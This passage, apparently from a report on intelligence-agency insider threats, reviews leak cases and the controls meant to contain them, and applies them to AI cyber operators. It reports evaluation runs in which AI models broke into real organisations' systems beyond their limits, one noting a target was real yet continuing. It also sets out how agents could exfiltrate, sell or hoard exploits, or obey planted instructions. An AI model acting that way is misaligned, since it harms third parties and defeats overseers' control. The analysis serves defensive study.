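The theory that the tools came from a forgotten server also explains the later releases less well. The April 2017 cache included internal slides about an NSA intrusion into a company that provides banking services, and an operator had no obvious reason to put those on an attack server. Someone with access to the NSA's network could have taken the slides and the tools together.

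*Is the Shadow Brokers leak the latest in a series?*, a 2016 article on the blog Electrospaces, makes a different argument for an unknown leaker. It compares the files with earlier leaks of very sensitive NSA documents that nobody had attributed to Snowden, and suggests that all of them came from the same second source. Some of the leaked tools share names with entries in a catalogue of NSA hacking equipment that Der Spiegel published in 2013. But even if there was one source, it need not have been an employee, because a foreign service inside the NSA's network could also have sent documents to journalists.

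The case for a foreign intelligence service rests mainly on the publisher's behaviour. In August 2016 Schneier reasoned that someone had taken the files in 2013, kept quiet for three years, and then wanted the world to know. He thought only China or Russia was likely to do this, and his bet was Russia. He read the release as a warning to the Obama administration not to punish Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee. *Shadow Brokers Releases the Rest of Their NSA Hacking Tools* (Schneier, 2017) repeats the argument. It is a reasonable guess about who published the files, but it is weak evidence of how the publisher first obtained them.

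CCDCOE's *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*, a case summary from NATO's cyber defence centre, mentions both a compromised server and an employee's mistake as possible explanations, without favouring either. An attack server would explain the first archive well, but the slides suggest that at least some of the later material came from inside the NSA, so the files may have had more than one source.

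### A Chinese group had some of the tools earlier

In 2019 the security company Symantec found that other hackers had used some of the NSA's tools before the Shadow Brokers released them. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the group Buckeye attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016, more than four months before the auction, with an exploit tool built to install a variant of DoublePulsar. An hour later the group attacked an educational institution in Belgium. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team for European Union institutions, identifies Buckeye as Chinese.

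Buckeye's variant of DoublePulsar appeared to support newer versions of Windows than the one the Shadow Brokers later released, and it had an extra layer of disguise that the tool's original authors may have added. Buckeye's exploit tool relied on two Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft at the time. Two of the NSA exploits released in April 2017 used one of these flaws. Buckeye never used FuzzBunch, so Symantec inferred that the group had obtained only a few of the NSA's tools.

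Symantec thought the technical evidence best supported the idea that Buckeye had built its own version of the Equation Group's tools from network traffic it had recorded, perhaps during an attack by the group. It also considered theft from a poorly secured server and a leak by a rogue member or associate of the Equation Group, but found less support for these.

Buckeye's tools do not explain how the Shadow Brokers got their much larger collection. But if Symantec's preferred explanation is right, an agency can lose a tool by using it against someone who is watching. An NSA tool in foreign hands is therefore weak evidence of an insider, and an agency that treats every loss as a betrayal may spend years investigating staff who did nothing wrong.

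### Two people who took NSA files home

Two men who worked for the NSA were meanwhile found to have kept secret files at home for years. One of them, Harold Martin, was a contractor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison* reports that at least seven companies employed him between December 1993 and August 2016 and assigned him to several agencies. He held clearances up to the highest levels. He admitted that, starting in the late 1990s, he took papers and digital files from secure sites and kept them in his house and car.

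The timing of Martin's arrest raised suspicion that he was connected to the leak. The U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's *United States of America v. Harold T. Martin, III* (2019) gives 27 August 2016 as the end of his offence, two weeks after the Shadow Brokers' announcement. The judge in his case disclosed in a 2018 opinion that the FBI had sought its search warrants partly because of cryptic Twitter messages, apparently from Martin, sent hours before the tools appeared online. The Washington Post reported in 2017, citing unnamed officials, that he had taken most of the hacking unit's tools.

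None of this shows that Martin gave the Shadow Brokers anything. He pleaded guilty to one count of wilfully retaining national defence information, and the government never charged him with passing it to anyone. DW reports that Judge Richard Bennett acknowledged at sentencing that there was no evidence Martin had intended to pass it on. The Shadow Brokers also continued to publish while he was in custody, so he could not have been running the releases. Someone could have stolen the tools from his home or his computers, but nobody has published evidence that this happened.

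Nghia Pho was a developer in Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit that had offered Snowden a job. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*, he took highly classified papers and digital files to his house in Maryland from 2010 to March 2015. He told the court that he wanted to do extra work at home and earn a better performance review. If that is true, he broke the rules while trying to do his job well.

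Pho's files may have reached someone else. In 2017, newspapers reported that Russian hackers had obtained NSA material from an employee's home computer that ran Kaspersky's antivirus software, and some of the newspapers later identified the employee as Pho. Kaspersky said its software had copied NSA code from a customer's computer in 2014 while looking for malware, but that the company had deleted the code and not shared it. Pho, like Martin, pleaded guilty only to retention, and no court has found that the Shadow Brokers got their material from his files.

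Hoarding does damage even if no adversary ever sees the files. At Martin's sentencing, prosecutors said the government often has to treat such material as compromised and change or abandon the programmes it describes. In Pho's case, the US attorney said the NSA had abandoned important initiatives, "at great economic and operational cost".

### An executive who sold exploits

Peter Williams stole hacking tools for money. He had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA, before he joined a company that became part of Trenchant. Trenchant, owned by the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the US government and its allies. Williams's guilty plea established most of the facts, so his case is far better documented than the Shadow Brokers leak.

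Prosecutors charged Peter Williams in October 2025 with two counts of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Peter Williams* (2025) lists seven secrets stolen between April 2022 and June 2025 and an eighth stolen between June and August 2025, all intended for a buyer in Russia. Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October. The buyer was the broker Operation Zero. The department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* does not name the broker but says it advertised itself as a reseller to customers including the Russian government.

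According to court papers described in the journalist Kim Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced*, in April 2022 Williams opened an email account under the name John Taylor and agreed to sell his first exploit for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. He signed a separate contract for each tool, one of them worth $2 million. The contracts included further payments if he kept the tools working after software makers changed their products. In total they were worth more than $4 million to him, of which prosecutors say he collected about $1.3 million.

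Trenchant kept the code on a network with no internet connection, but Williams simply downloaded it to a portable hard drive in Sydney and Washington, moved it to a personal computer, and removed anything that pointed to him or the company. He also had "super user" access, as Zetter calls it in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, which let him see all the activity, logs and data on the secure network, including records that might have exposed him.

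In October 2024 the FBI warned Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. Trenchant had just made Williams general manager, and the person running the internal inquiry reported to him. The inquiry concluded that only a former employee had compromised the network, by improperly connecting an isolated device to the internet. Four months later Williams suspended a developer, and the company then fired him. Colleagues later told the developer that the company suspected him of leaking Chrome exploits. He denied it and said he worked only on iPhones. Prosecutors said Williams had stood by while the man took the blame, but the court papers do not establish that Williams deliberately framed him.

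In June 2025 Williams agreed to supply another tool for $500,000, and he sent it days before a voluntary interview with the FBI on 2 July. When the agents asked how someone could have stolen the code, he described an insider copying it to an external device, the method he had used. In a second interview on 6 August, the agents produced his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

Williams's motive is partly in dispute. He wrote to the court about burnout, anxiety and years of depression, and his brother mentioned financial pressure. Prosecutors replied that Trenchant had paid him more than $2.25 million during the period of the thefts and that he had wanted a bigger house and more jewellery. These accounts are compatible, but his pay makes it hard to blame the thefts on need.

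In February 2026 a judge sentenced Williams to 87 months in prison. Three months later she ordered him to pay $10 million in restitution, on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zetter's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on his own estimate of what two of the tools were worth. Evidence of the company's actual losses remains sealed.

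It is also unclear where the tools ended up. The US Treasury says Operation Zero resold them to at least one unauthorised user (The Hacker News, *Defense Contractor Employee Jailed for Selling 8 Zero-Days to Russian Broker*, 2026). While he was still selling, Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians. In March 2026 Google described Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Coruna*, 2026). *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) reported that L3Harris probably built the kit and that Russian government hackers and Chinese criminals both obtained it. But Pixel Envy's *TechCrunch* notes that nobody has explained how Coruna leaked, and prosecutors have never said which products Williams's tools attacked.

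### Taking skills to another government

Former operators can also damage an agency's interests without copying anything, because they leave with their training. In Project Raven, a hacking operation in Abu Dhabi, more than a dozen former US intelligence staff helped the government of the United Arab Emirates spy on militants and rival governments, but also on journalists and human rights activists. Reuters exposed the project in January 2019, relying heavily on Lori Stroud, a former NSA operative who had worked there. Stroud said she turned against the project when she learned that its targets included Americans.

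An American contractor first ran the work under a US export licence. An Emirati company, DarkMatter, later took it over and offered the American staff jobs. In September 2021 the Justice Department announced a settlement with three former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had all worked in US intelligence or the military. The charges concerned computer hacking and supplying military-related services without a licence. According to the department, they had moved to the Emirati company for higher pay and kept working without a licence despite repeated warnings that they needed one. They helped create KARMA, a system that could break into a phone without its owner clicking on anything.

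The three men agreed to pay about $1.7 million between them and to accept a lifetime ban on US security clearances. In return, the department agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men kept to the terms. The settlement was not a conviction, although they accepted responsibility for the conduct it described.

This was defection only in a loose sense, because the men no longer had access to an American agency's systems, and working for a foreign government is not always illegal. They did take knowledge of how to find targets, obtain exploits and run an operation. They had learned much of this in government service, and an employer cannot take back knowledge the way it can cancel a password.

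### The cases compared

Times in the table run from the first known theft or misuse to the point where the organisation or the public learned of it.

| Case | Role | Access | Motive | Time to detection | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden | NSA contractor, first an administrator and later an analyst | Administrator rights and, according to Congress, colleagues' credentials | Disputed: objection to surveillance, resentment, or both | About 11 months | Up to 1.5 million documents |
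| Joshua Schulte | CIA developer | A server login that administrators had overlooked | Revenge, according to prosecutors | Almost a year | At least 180 gigabytes, including code for hacking tools |
| Shadow Brokers | Unknown; perhaps no insider | Unknown | Unknown | About three years, if the files left in 2013 | NSA exploits, implants and internal slides |
| Harold Martin | Contractor at several agencies | Cleared access to files and secure sites | Unclear; no evidence that he meant to pass files on | Nearly 20 years | A vast store of secret files, with no proven recipient |
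| Nghia Pho | Developer in the NSA's hacking unit | Files for highly classified projects | Extra work at home, by his own account | About five years | Secret files; whether anyone else obtained them is contested |
| Peter Williams | Executive at a private exploit maker | "Super user" rights on the secure network | Money | Two and a half years to notice the loss, and over three to identify him | Eight exploit components |
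| Project Raven managers | Former US intelligence and military staff | Skills and knowledge from earlier work | Higher pay | About three years until the press exposed it | Expertise in running intrusions |

Snowden's and Schulte's thefts were discovered within about a year, largely because the stolen material was published. The Shadow Brokers' files may have been taken from the NSA about three years before anyone published them. Martin, Pho and Williams published nothing, and their thefts went unnoticed for two and a half to nearly 20 years. Since a theft may never be discovered if the thief publishes nothing, these seven cases cannot show which kind of defection is most common.

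### What an AI agent could do

An AI agent could do most of what these people did, since they mainly copied data to places where it didn't belong. An agent that can read a tool and has some connection to the outside could leak it. It could also sell the tool. Williams needed an email account, a way to receive cryptocurrency and the ability to negotiate and provide technical support, and an agent with internet access might manage all of these. It is less clear why an agent would want the money. An outsider who could plant instructions in the material the agent reads would not need to pay, because he could tell it to send him the tool.

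Hoarding doesn't require a hostile motive either. Pho said he took files home to get more work done, and an agent might save exploits in its memory or in an unapproved folder because they would help with its next task. The agency would then have unguarded copies. An AI operator could also leave tools on an attack server, as the NSA operative may have done, and this could happen at a larger scale if many instances were working at once.

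An adversary might also capture the self-copying agents that the US Army wants under ECHOTRIBBLE, since each copy would run on an adversary's machine. Buckeye may have rebuilt an NSA tool from network traffic alone, and a captured agent would give an adversary much more to study. If the agent ran its model locally, the adversary could take the weights too.

Project Raven has a less direct equivalent among AI agents. An instance cannot resign and join another government, and the agency can erase what the instance learned on the job by deleting its memory and every backup. But training can put knowledge into the model's weights. If an agency trained a model on its own exploits and records of past operations, anyone who copied the weights could run as many experienced operators as their computers could support. A company that trained a model on the agency's records and then sold it could pass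 on some of the same expertise without any theft.

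## Compartmentation: limiting what any one operator can reach

As an administrator, Snowden could copy files from across the NSA's network, and developers on the CIA's DevLAN could open tools for projects they had no part in. Agencies use compartmentation to prevent this. They divide information, tools and people so that each person can reach only what their task requires. A defector can then take only part of what the agency holds, even if the agency didn't know in advance who would defect.

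### How agencies divide their secrets

Agencies first divide information by classification level, which in the United States is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. An official sets each document's level according to the damage its disclosure would do, and the agency vets people for access up to a given level. Levels alone keep few people out, because so many hold the same clearance.

A clearance makes a person eligible to see a document, but under the need-to-know rule, whoever controls the document must also decide that the person's work requires it. The custodian of a paper file can ask why someone wants it, but on a computer network the decision becomes a permission setting, which works only if someone sets it narrowly and keeps it up to date.

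Agencies create named compartments for their most sensitive sources and projects. A person joins a compartment's access list after being briefed and signing a promise of secrecy. A document's marking often includes the compartment names. The CIA's report on the Vault 7 theft, for example, is marked "Top Secret" followed by HCS, for information from human sources, and SI, for intercepted communications. A reader needed a Top Secret clearance and access to both compartments.

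Separate networks add a physical barrier. A computer with no outside connection cannot send files out, and an agency can keep one project's files on machines that other projects' staff cannot log in to. DevLAN was isolated from outside networks but had few internal divisions, so anyone with a login was already inside the barrier.

When the task ends, an administrator should close the account and take the person off the list. This often doesn't happen, which is one reason for the build-up of permissions that Martin and Mercer describe. They also point out that employees remember what they have learned, which an administrator can't delete.

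Compartmentation also helps after a leak. If only twelve people had access to a stolen tool, investigators can start with those twelve. In Schulte's case, by contrast, his lawyer could tell the jury that hundreds of people could get into the network. Compartmentation can also force an insider to take risks. According to the House Intelligence Committee, Snowden had to ask colleagues for their credentials to open some files. Each request gave a colleague a chance to report him, though apparently nobody did.

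Administrators are the weak point in compartmentation, because whoever runs the servers can often reach every compartment on them. Backups cause a similar problem. A backup gathers everything on a system into one place, regardless of the live system's access lists, so dividing the live systems protects much less if the backups are kept together. Prosecutors said that Schulte copied backup files.

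### What it costs, and why units drop it

Compartmentation slows work because people have to wait for someone to approve their access. Two teams may also each spend months on an exploit for the same flaw because neither knows about the other. The most serious problem is that people can fail to connect facts held in different compartments. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 concluded that American agencies had failed to pool what they knew about the plotters, and it urged them to move from "need to know" to "need to share".

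A Pentagon memo blamed outdated classification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangered the department's mission, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026). The department is responding with a pilot programme in which AI will help manage classification. The AI system would then be part of the compartmentation, and a mistake in its markings could open a file to people and agents who should not see it.

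Units tend to drop compartmentation under pressure because it gets in the way of work every day and helps only if someone defects, possibly years later and under a different manager. At the CIA, most of the managers running the hacking centre when the task force reported had joined it after the theft. The task force blamed a culture that had "prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security". WikiLeaks published material from two systems, a code repository and a set of shared documentation pages, both of which exist to let developers see one another's work. A developer who can reuse a colleague's code finishes sooner, so the people best placed to notice that access was too wide also benefited from it.

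The same pressure already applies to AI tools. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an unnamed US official who said that with a commercial model at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. He also complained that he could not have the government's tool inside his inbox. An inbox contains messages about everything its owner works on, so this access would let one AI system reach material from several tasks.

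### The Gold folder

The Vault 7 theft offers a rough natural comparison. Most of the cyber weapons on DevLAN were not compartmented, and WikiLeaks published material from that network. But the CIA's task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks never got the "Gold folder" of finished tools. In American intelligence reports, moderate confidence means a judgement is plausible but not well corroborated.

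The task force gave three reasons for this judgement. The Gold folder was better protected. WikiLeaks kept publishing from the code repository, although the Gold folder contained newer versions that were easier to use. And the folder took up several terabytes, which made it harder to carry out of the building.

The last reason weakens the comparison considerably, since a thief might have left the folder behind because of its size even if it had been as open as everything else. But size would have been a serious obstacle only if the theft was fairly small. A thief who took 34 terabytes, the top of the task force's range, could have taken the Gold folder too. The argument from what WikiLeaks published is also indirect, because a publisher may hold material back, and WikiLeaks claimed to have released only a small part of its archive.

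The Gold folder is consistent with the idea that closer protection saved the finished tools, but it cannot establish this alone, because it is one case with an uncertain outcome and at least two possible explanations. The case for compartmentation rests more on the fact that nobody can copy a file they cannot reach.

The task force judged that zero-day exploits and offensive cyber tools were exceptionally vulnerable and under exceptional threat, so its recommendation A5 called for "segmentation of knowledge, tools, and people" and strict need-to-know access. Separating tools means that a developer on one project cannot open another project's code. Separating knowledge means also restricting manuals, target details and shared documentation pages, which can reveal how a tool works without the code. Separating people means organising teams so that colleagues do not learn one another's secrets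 by working side by side. The recommendation called for both technical barriers and rules. DevLAN had complied with the old rules, so stricter ones were needed, but rules alone would have depended on everyone obeying them.

### One task's files and no memory of the last

An agency could compartment an AI instance more strictly than any person. It could start an instance for one task, give it only that task's files and a credential that expires within hours, then shut it down and erase its memory when the task ended. A person who changes projects remembers the earlier work, whereas a new instance starts with only what the agency gives it. The agency could also duplicate more work across compartments, since it would not have to recruit and train twenty people to staff twenty of them.

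*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes systems that companies already sell to do some of this for analysts. The documents stay in a secure library outside the model. When an analyst asks a question, software searches the library for relevant passages and passes them to the model, which writes an answer. This technique is called *retrieval-augmented generation*. An analyst who works on Iraq gets a library of documents for that job, so a search for secret sources in China returns nothing. Many of these systems delete the questions and answers when the session ends.

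If an assistant could search all of an agency's files, "compartmentalization goes out the window", according to Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company prepares documents for AI systems to search. He has a commercial interest in the problem, but an analyst who cannot open a file could indeed ask the assistant what it contains. The Cipher Brief's *Before the IC Trusts AI* warns that leaks could also happen by accident. An AI tool may have access to sources that its user is not allowed to see, so a harmless request for a summary could reveal protected information. An agency should therefore limit each instance to files that the task requires and that everyone who will read its output is allowed to see.

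Narrow access has the same drawback for an AI agent as for a person. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst quoted by German, calls it "kind of a Catch-22", because an AI system with too much information is dangerous and one with too little cannot do its job. An AI operator planning an intrusion may need to know whether another team is already in the same network, which is the kind of fact that compartments hide. The temptation to widen access may be stronger than with people, because no analyst can read everything an agency holds, but an AI system might read a large part of it and find connections that everyone else had missed. An instance with that much access would be in much the same position as Snowden.

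Erasing an instance's memory also destroys evidence. After a suspected defection, investigators would want records of the instance's instructions, what it read and what it did. The agency would have to keep those records where the instance could not reach them, and would have to compartment them too, because they would contain secrets from every task.

### Secrets in the weights

Erasing an instance's memory does not change the model's weights. If an agency trains a model on secret documents, the model carries what it learned into every compartment where the agency runs it, and some of the documents' contents may appear in its answers. A secure library therefore works only for secrets that are not already in the model.

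In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks had previously read such data but had not been trained on it. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a model would be trained on the data in an accredited data centre. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department planned to test the idea first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

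Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that a model trained on classified data could respond more accurately to situations that resemble past events the public never heard about. But the reported safeguards mostly protect the data from the AI company during training, and they leave open who may use the model afterwards. For example, a surveillance report that only thirty people may read could influence the answers that thousands receive.

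It is unclear how far this has gone. Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that a company had already used the department's data in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples, but they do not say that the data was classified. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for the military's classified networks has a heading about testing, evaluating and refining "OpenAI Mission Models", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), but the government blacked out everything under it. The refining could involve training on classified data or something much more ordinary.

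*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) proposes that companies facing the same problem let a person use a fine-tuned model only if that person may see all the data that went into it. In its experiments, users could extract training data from fine-tuned models despite existing defences. As the paper notes, this strict rule could leave a model with very few authorised users, or none. If an agency had twenty compartments and nobody was cleared for all of them, nobody could use a model trained on everything. Letting people use it anyway would in effect merge the compartments.

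An agency could instead train one version of the model for each compartment. It could keep a shared base model and train only a small add-on module on each compartment's data. *Permit* (2026), a paper on access control in language models, warns that the work of maintaining separate modules grows with the number of roles, permission levels and domains. That work might be acceptable for twenty compartments but not for hundreds, with people and projects moving between them.

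Agencies trust people with access to several compartments to remember which secrets they may mention to whom. Models are not yet reliable at this. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) compared three methods: giving the model the access rules in its instructions, checking permissions in a separate step, and fine-tuning the model to follow the rules. The models still allowed some requests they should have refused and refused some they should have allowed.

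Dividing up the weights does not look promising either. According to *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), it is nearly impossible to separate restricted knowledge cleanly from a model's general abilities without making the model worse. The paper proposes steering the model's internal activity according to the user's permissions while it produces an answer. This method may improve, but the secret remains in the weights, and the model could reveal it if the steering fails. If an agency keeps its secrets in libraries rather than in the weights, it has a barrier that does not depend on the model's behaviour.

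### Boundaries that an AI operator might break

Logins, permissions and other software controls separate the compartments on a network. An AI operator's main skill is getting past such controls in other people's networks, and it could use the same skill on its own agency's network. Human operators could too, but an agency may run far more AI instances than it could employ people, and each instance can work without rest.

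There is little public evidence of how well a classified network would hold up against a capable model. Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* (2026) relays a June 2026 Associated Press report in which an unnamed US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had identified weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. Senator Mark Warner went much further at a hearing, saying that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, a claim he attributed to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. The official's account is safer to rely on, because Warner's claim was secondhand and the official said only that the model had found weaknesses, not that it had exploited them. Even if only the official's account is true, an agency should not assume that a permission setting alone would keep a capable model in its compartment.

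A boundary can also fail because nobody built it properly. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations.

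In the tests, a model had to find a piece of secret text hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using. None of the models had to break out of the environment to reach real systems. They looked for the text wherever they could and attacked those systems as though they were part of the exercise.

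The three models involved responded differently to signs that a target was real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 noted in its written reasoning that the system was real but carried on. In two of them it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 wrote early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. Malicious software it released ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped when it worked out that it had compromised a system unconnected to the test. This model was the newest of the three, but Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and that it would need more tests to conclude that newer models behave better.

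Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It has an obvious interest in that reading, though the false instruction supports it. For an agency that relies on compartments, the outcome would be much the same either way. Anthropic had treated the environment as sealed on the basis of its instructions and its arrangement with Irregular, much as the CIA had certified DevLAN. The earliest incident happened in April, but Anthropic found it only in late July, and the two organisations it managed to contact had noticed nothing. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) lists a temporary halt in AI training among the consequences.

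Telling an AI agent that it has no internet access does not block that access, and in these tests it also gave the models a reason to treat real systems as fake. Anthropic says that checking every path to the internet beforehand and watching the logs during the tests would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An agency could do the same for each compartment by trying to reach forbidden files and networks from the instance's position before the instance starts work. It would have to repeat the check whenever someone changed the system, since a single new connection could undo the separation.

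### One model in twenty compartments

Compartmentation limits losses as long as the people in different compartments do not all defect together. That condition may fail for AI operators if the same model works in every compartment.

Suppose an agency has twenty compartments, each staffed by one person who has a 1% chance of defecting in a given year, independently of the others. On average, the agency loses 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 compartments a year. It would lose all twenty in the same year only if all twenty people defected, and the chance of that is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

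Now suppose twenty instances of one model do the work, with a 1% chance in a given year that a fault in the weights makes every instance defect. The average loss is still 0.2 compartments (1% of twenty), but the chance of losing all twenty is now 1%. The last row of the table shows the result if the agency splits the compartments equally between two models, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault.

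| Who works in the twenty compartments | Average number lost | Chance of losing none | Chance of losing all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent staff | 0.2 | 82% | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| Instances of one model | 0.2 | 99% | 1% |
| Instances of two models, ten compartments each | 0.2 | 98% | 0.01% |

The agency with one model would usually seem to be doing better, because it would lose nothing in 99 years out of 100, while the agency with human staff would lose at least one compartment in nearly one year out of five. A long clean record would therefore be little evidence of safety. Comparing average losses also leaves out how much worse it is to lose everything at once. An agency that loses one compartment can keep working with the other nineteen while it replaces the stolen tools, but an agency that loses all twenty has none left to work with.

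The 1% figures are invented, and both cases are simplified. Real staff are not fully independent, because they share managers, administrators and sometimes grievances. A fault in a model might also appear only in certain tasks, leaving some compartments unaffected. These corrections would narrow the gap between the two cases, but they seem unlikely to close it, because it spans 38 orders of magnitude.

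Governments have already relied heavily on single models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model" on its classified systems and called this a mistake, according to Vincent. In June, several parts of the NSA lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). This loss of service involved no defection, but it shows how one decision about one model can affect many offices at once.

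The Pentagon is now moving to several models from different companies. Michael's main reason was performance, since the leading model changes from month to month and he did not want the military stuck with one that had fallen behind. If every unit then picks the current best model, they may all end up with the same one again. To get the benefit in the table's last row, an agency would have to deliberately assign different models to different compartments and accept that some operators would use the second-best.

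## Two-person rules: requiring a second operator to agree

Compartmentation does little to restrain administrators, who can often reach every compartment. A two-person rule limits what even they can do alone by requiring two authorised people to take part in a sensitive act. A defector then needs an accomplice or an inattentive partner.

### From missile launches to encryption keys

The best-known two-person rule governs the launch of nuclear missiles. In an American Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A similar rule bars anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon, even to repair it.

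American agencies also require two people to open the safes that hold their most sensitive cryptographic keys, the secret numbers that let their holders read coded messages. Each safe has two combination locks, and nobody knows both combinations. Without such a barrier, John Walker, a communications specialist in the US Navy, was able to copy key lists on his own and sell them to the Soviet Union from the late 1960s. His spying continued until his arrest in 1985.

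Software can also split the key itself. To divide a secret number K between two people, a computer picks a random number R, gives R to one and gives K − R to the other. Adding the two shares gives K. If the arithmetic wraps round at some fixed large number, as hours do on a clock, neither person can learn anything about K from their own share.

Two-person rules set the same conditions for missiles and for keys. Both people must be authorised and qualified for the task, each must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step, and neither may hold everything needed to finish alone. One person prepares the act, and the other checks it against their orders and then either refuses or supplies the missing key, combination or approval.

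A two-person rule restrains people partly by withholding something they need to act alone, such as a credential, and partly by forcing a would-be defector to involve a colleague, who may report the attempt. A missing credential would stop an AI operator too, but the risk of being reported might not, because it deters only an agent that acts as though it has something to lose.

### The NSA's reforms after Snowden

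In June 2013 Keith Alexander, then head of the NSA, said the agency would introduce a two-person rule for its roughly 1,000 system administrators, many of them contractors. That August he said it would cut the number of administrators by about 90%, mainly by automating their work. The NSA grouped its reforms into a campaign called Secure the Net, which grew to 40 initiatives.

According to Nextgov's *NSA Hasn't Implemented Post-Snowden Security Fixes, Audit Finds* (2018), the two-person rule was meant to prevent anyone from reaching sensitive information without another employee's approval. The initiative that auditors later examined covered only entry to data centres and machine rooms. Snowden had copied files over the network from a desk, so controlling entry to those rooms would not have stopped him. The NSA may have applied the rule elsewhere too, but the government has blacked out most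 of the list of 40 initiatives.

Congress told the Department of Defense Inspector General to find out whether the NSA had fixed the weaknesses that Snowden exploited. In an audit dated 29 August 2016, the inspector general examined seven initiatives that limited or monitored privileged access. The auditors visited the NSA's headquarters, its Texas centre, the Utah Data Center, and a research laboratory at North Carolina State University. These sites were not a statistical sample, so the findings may not hold for the whole agency.

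| Initiative | What the auditors found in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Design a new system of tiers for administrators' access | Done |
| Count the administrators and remove unneeded rights | Done |
| Require two people for access to data centres and machine rooms | Partly done |
| Require two-stage authentication for administrators | Partly done |
| Use technology to oversee privileged users | Not done effectively |
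| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done effectively |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents, who may move data on removable media | Not done effectively |

Staff followed consistent procedures for authorising entry to the machine rooms, but controls inside were weaker. The auditors saw unlocked server racks at every site except headquarters. The NSA had no guidance on managing the keys and did not sufficiently oversee people and equipment inside the rooms. So two people could enter together, as the rule required, and one could open a rack while the other was looking elsewhere. To prevent this, an agency has to apply the rule to opening the rack itself.

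The NSA also had trouble counting the people it meant to restrain. Before the reforms, it did not know how many privileged users it had, and it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used for an early figure. It took away some users' rights and made them reapply, then reported the new total as a reduction. The auditors said it should have treated that total as a starting point. From then until May 2016, the number of privileged users kept rising. The list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's disclosures. After the NSA rebuilt the list in early 2014, the number of agents rose as well.

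In June 2015 the NSA told Congress that 34 of the 40 initiatives were complete. The inspector general found that some initiatives the NSA considered complete were only partly finished, and blamed the lack of an overall plan. According to the audit, the NSA's deputy chief information officer had repeatedly said that the agency was more concerned with acting than with assessing specific risks. The NSA cited the urgency of the moment and asked the auditors to describe its approach as "tactical" or "reactionary", but they kept their original wording.

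In its formal reply, the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and argued that no single measure could remove the insider threat, so it relied on several layers. The auditors accepted that nobody could eliminate the risk. But the monitoring layer was also incomplete, and a weak second check matters more when the first person isn't reliably monitored.

Press accounts of the audit differ on what the NSA had completed. ExecutiveGov wrote that the agency had carried out four of the seven measures, including two-person access. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) uses the phrase "implemented or partially implemented", which is closer to the audit.

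The Department of Defense Inspector General's *The National Security Agency Enterprise* (2017) reviewed more of the reforms, but the government blacked out nearly all of it, and the legible parts do not describe the two-person rule. A table shows that for eight of the report's ten recommendations, the NSA had either not agreed to act or not proposed an adequate remedy. One heading indicates that the agency carried out fewer random entrance inspections after a follow-on security initiative.

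The NSA's inspector general published its first unclassified overview in July 2018. Nextgov reported that the overview listed two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms among the important recommendations the agency had not yet properly carried out. As of 31 March that year, the NSA had 699 open recommendations in total, 76% of them overdue. Defense One (2019) reported the same criticism a year later. ClearanceJobs' *NSA OIG Report Card to Congress Highlights Insider Threat Program Issues* (2022) reported that two-person access was still on the list in February 2022.

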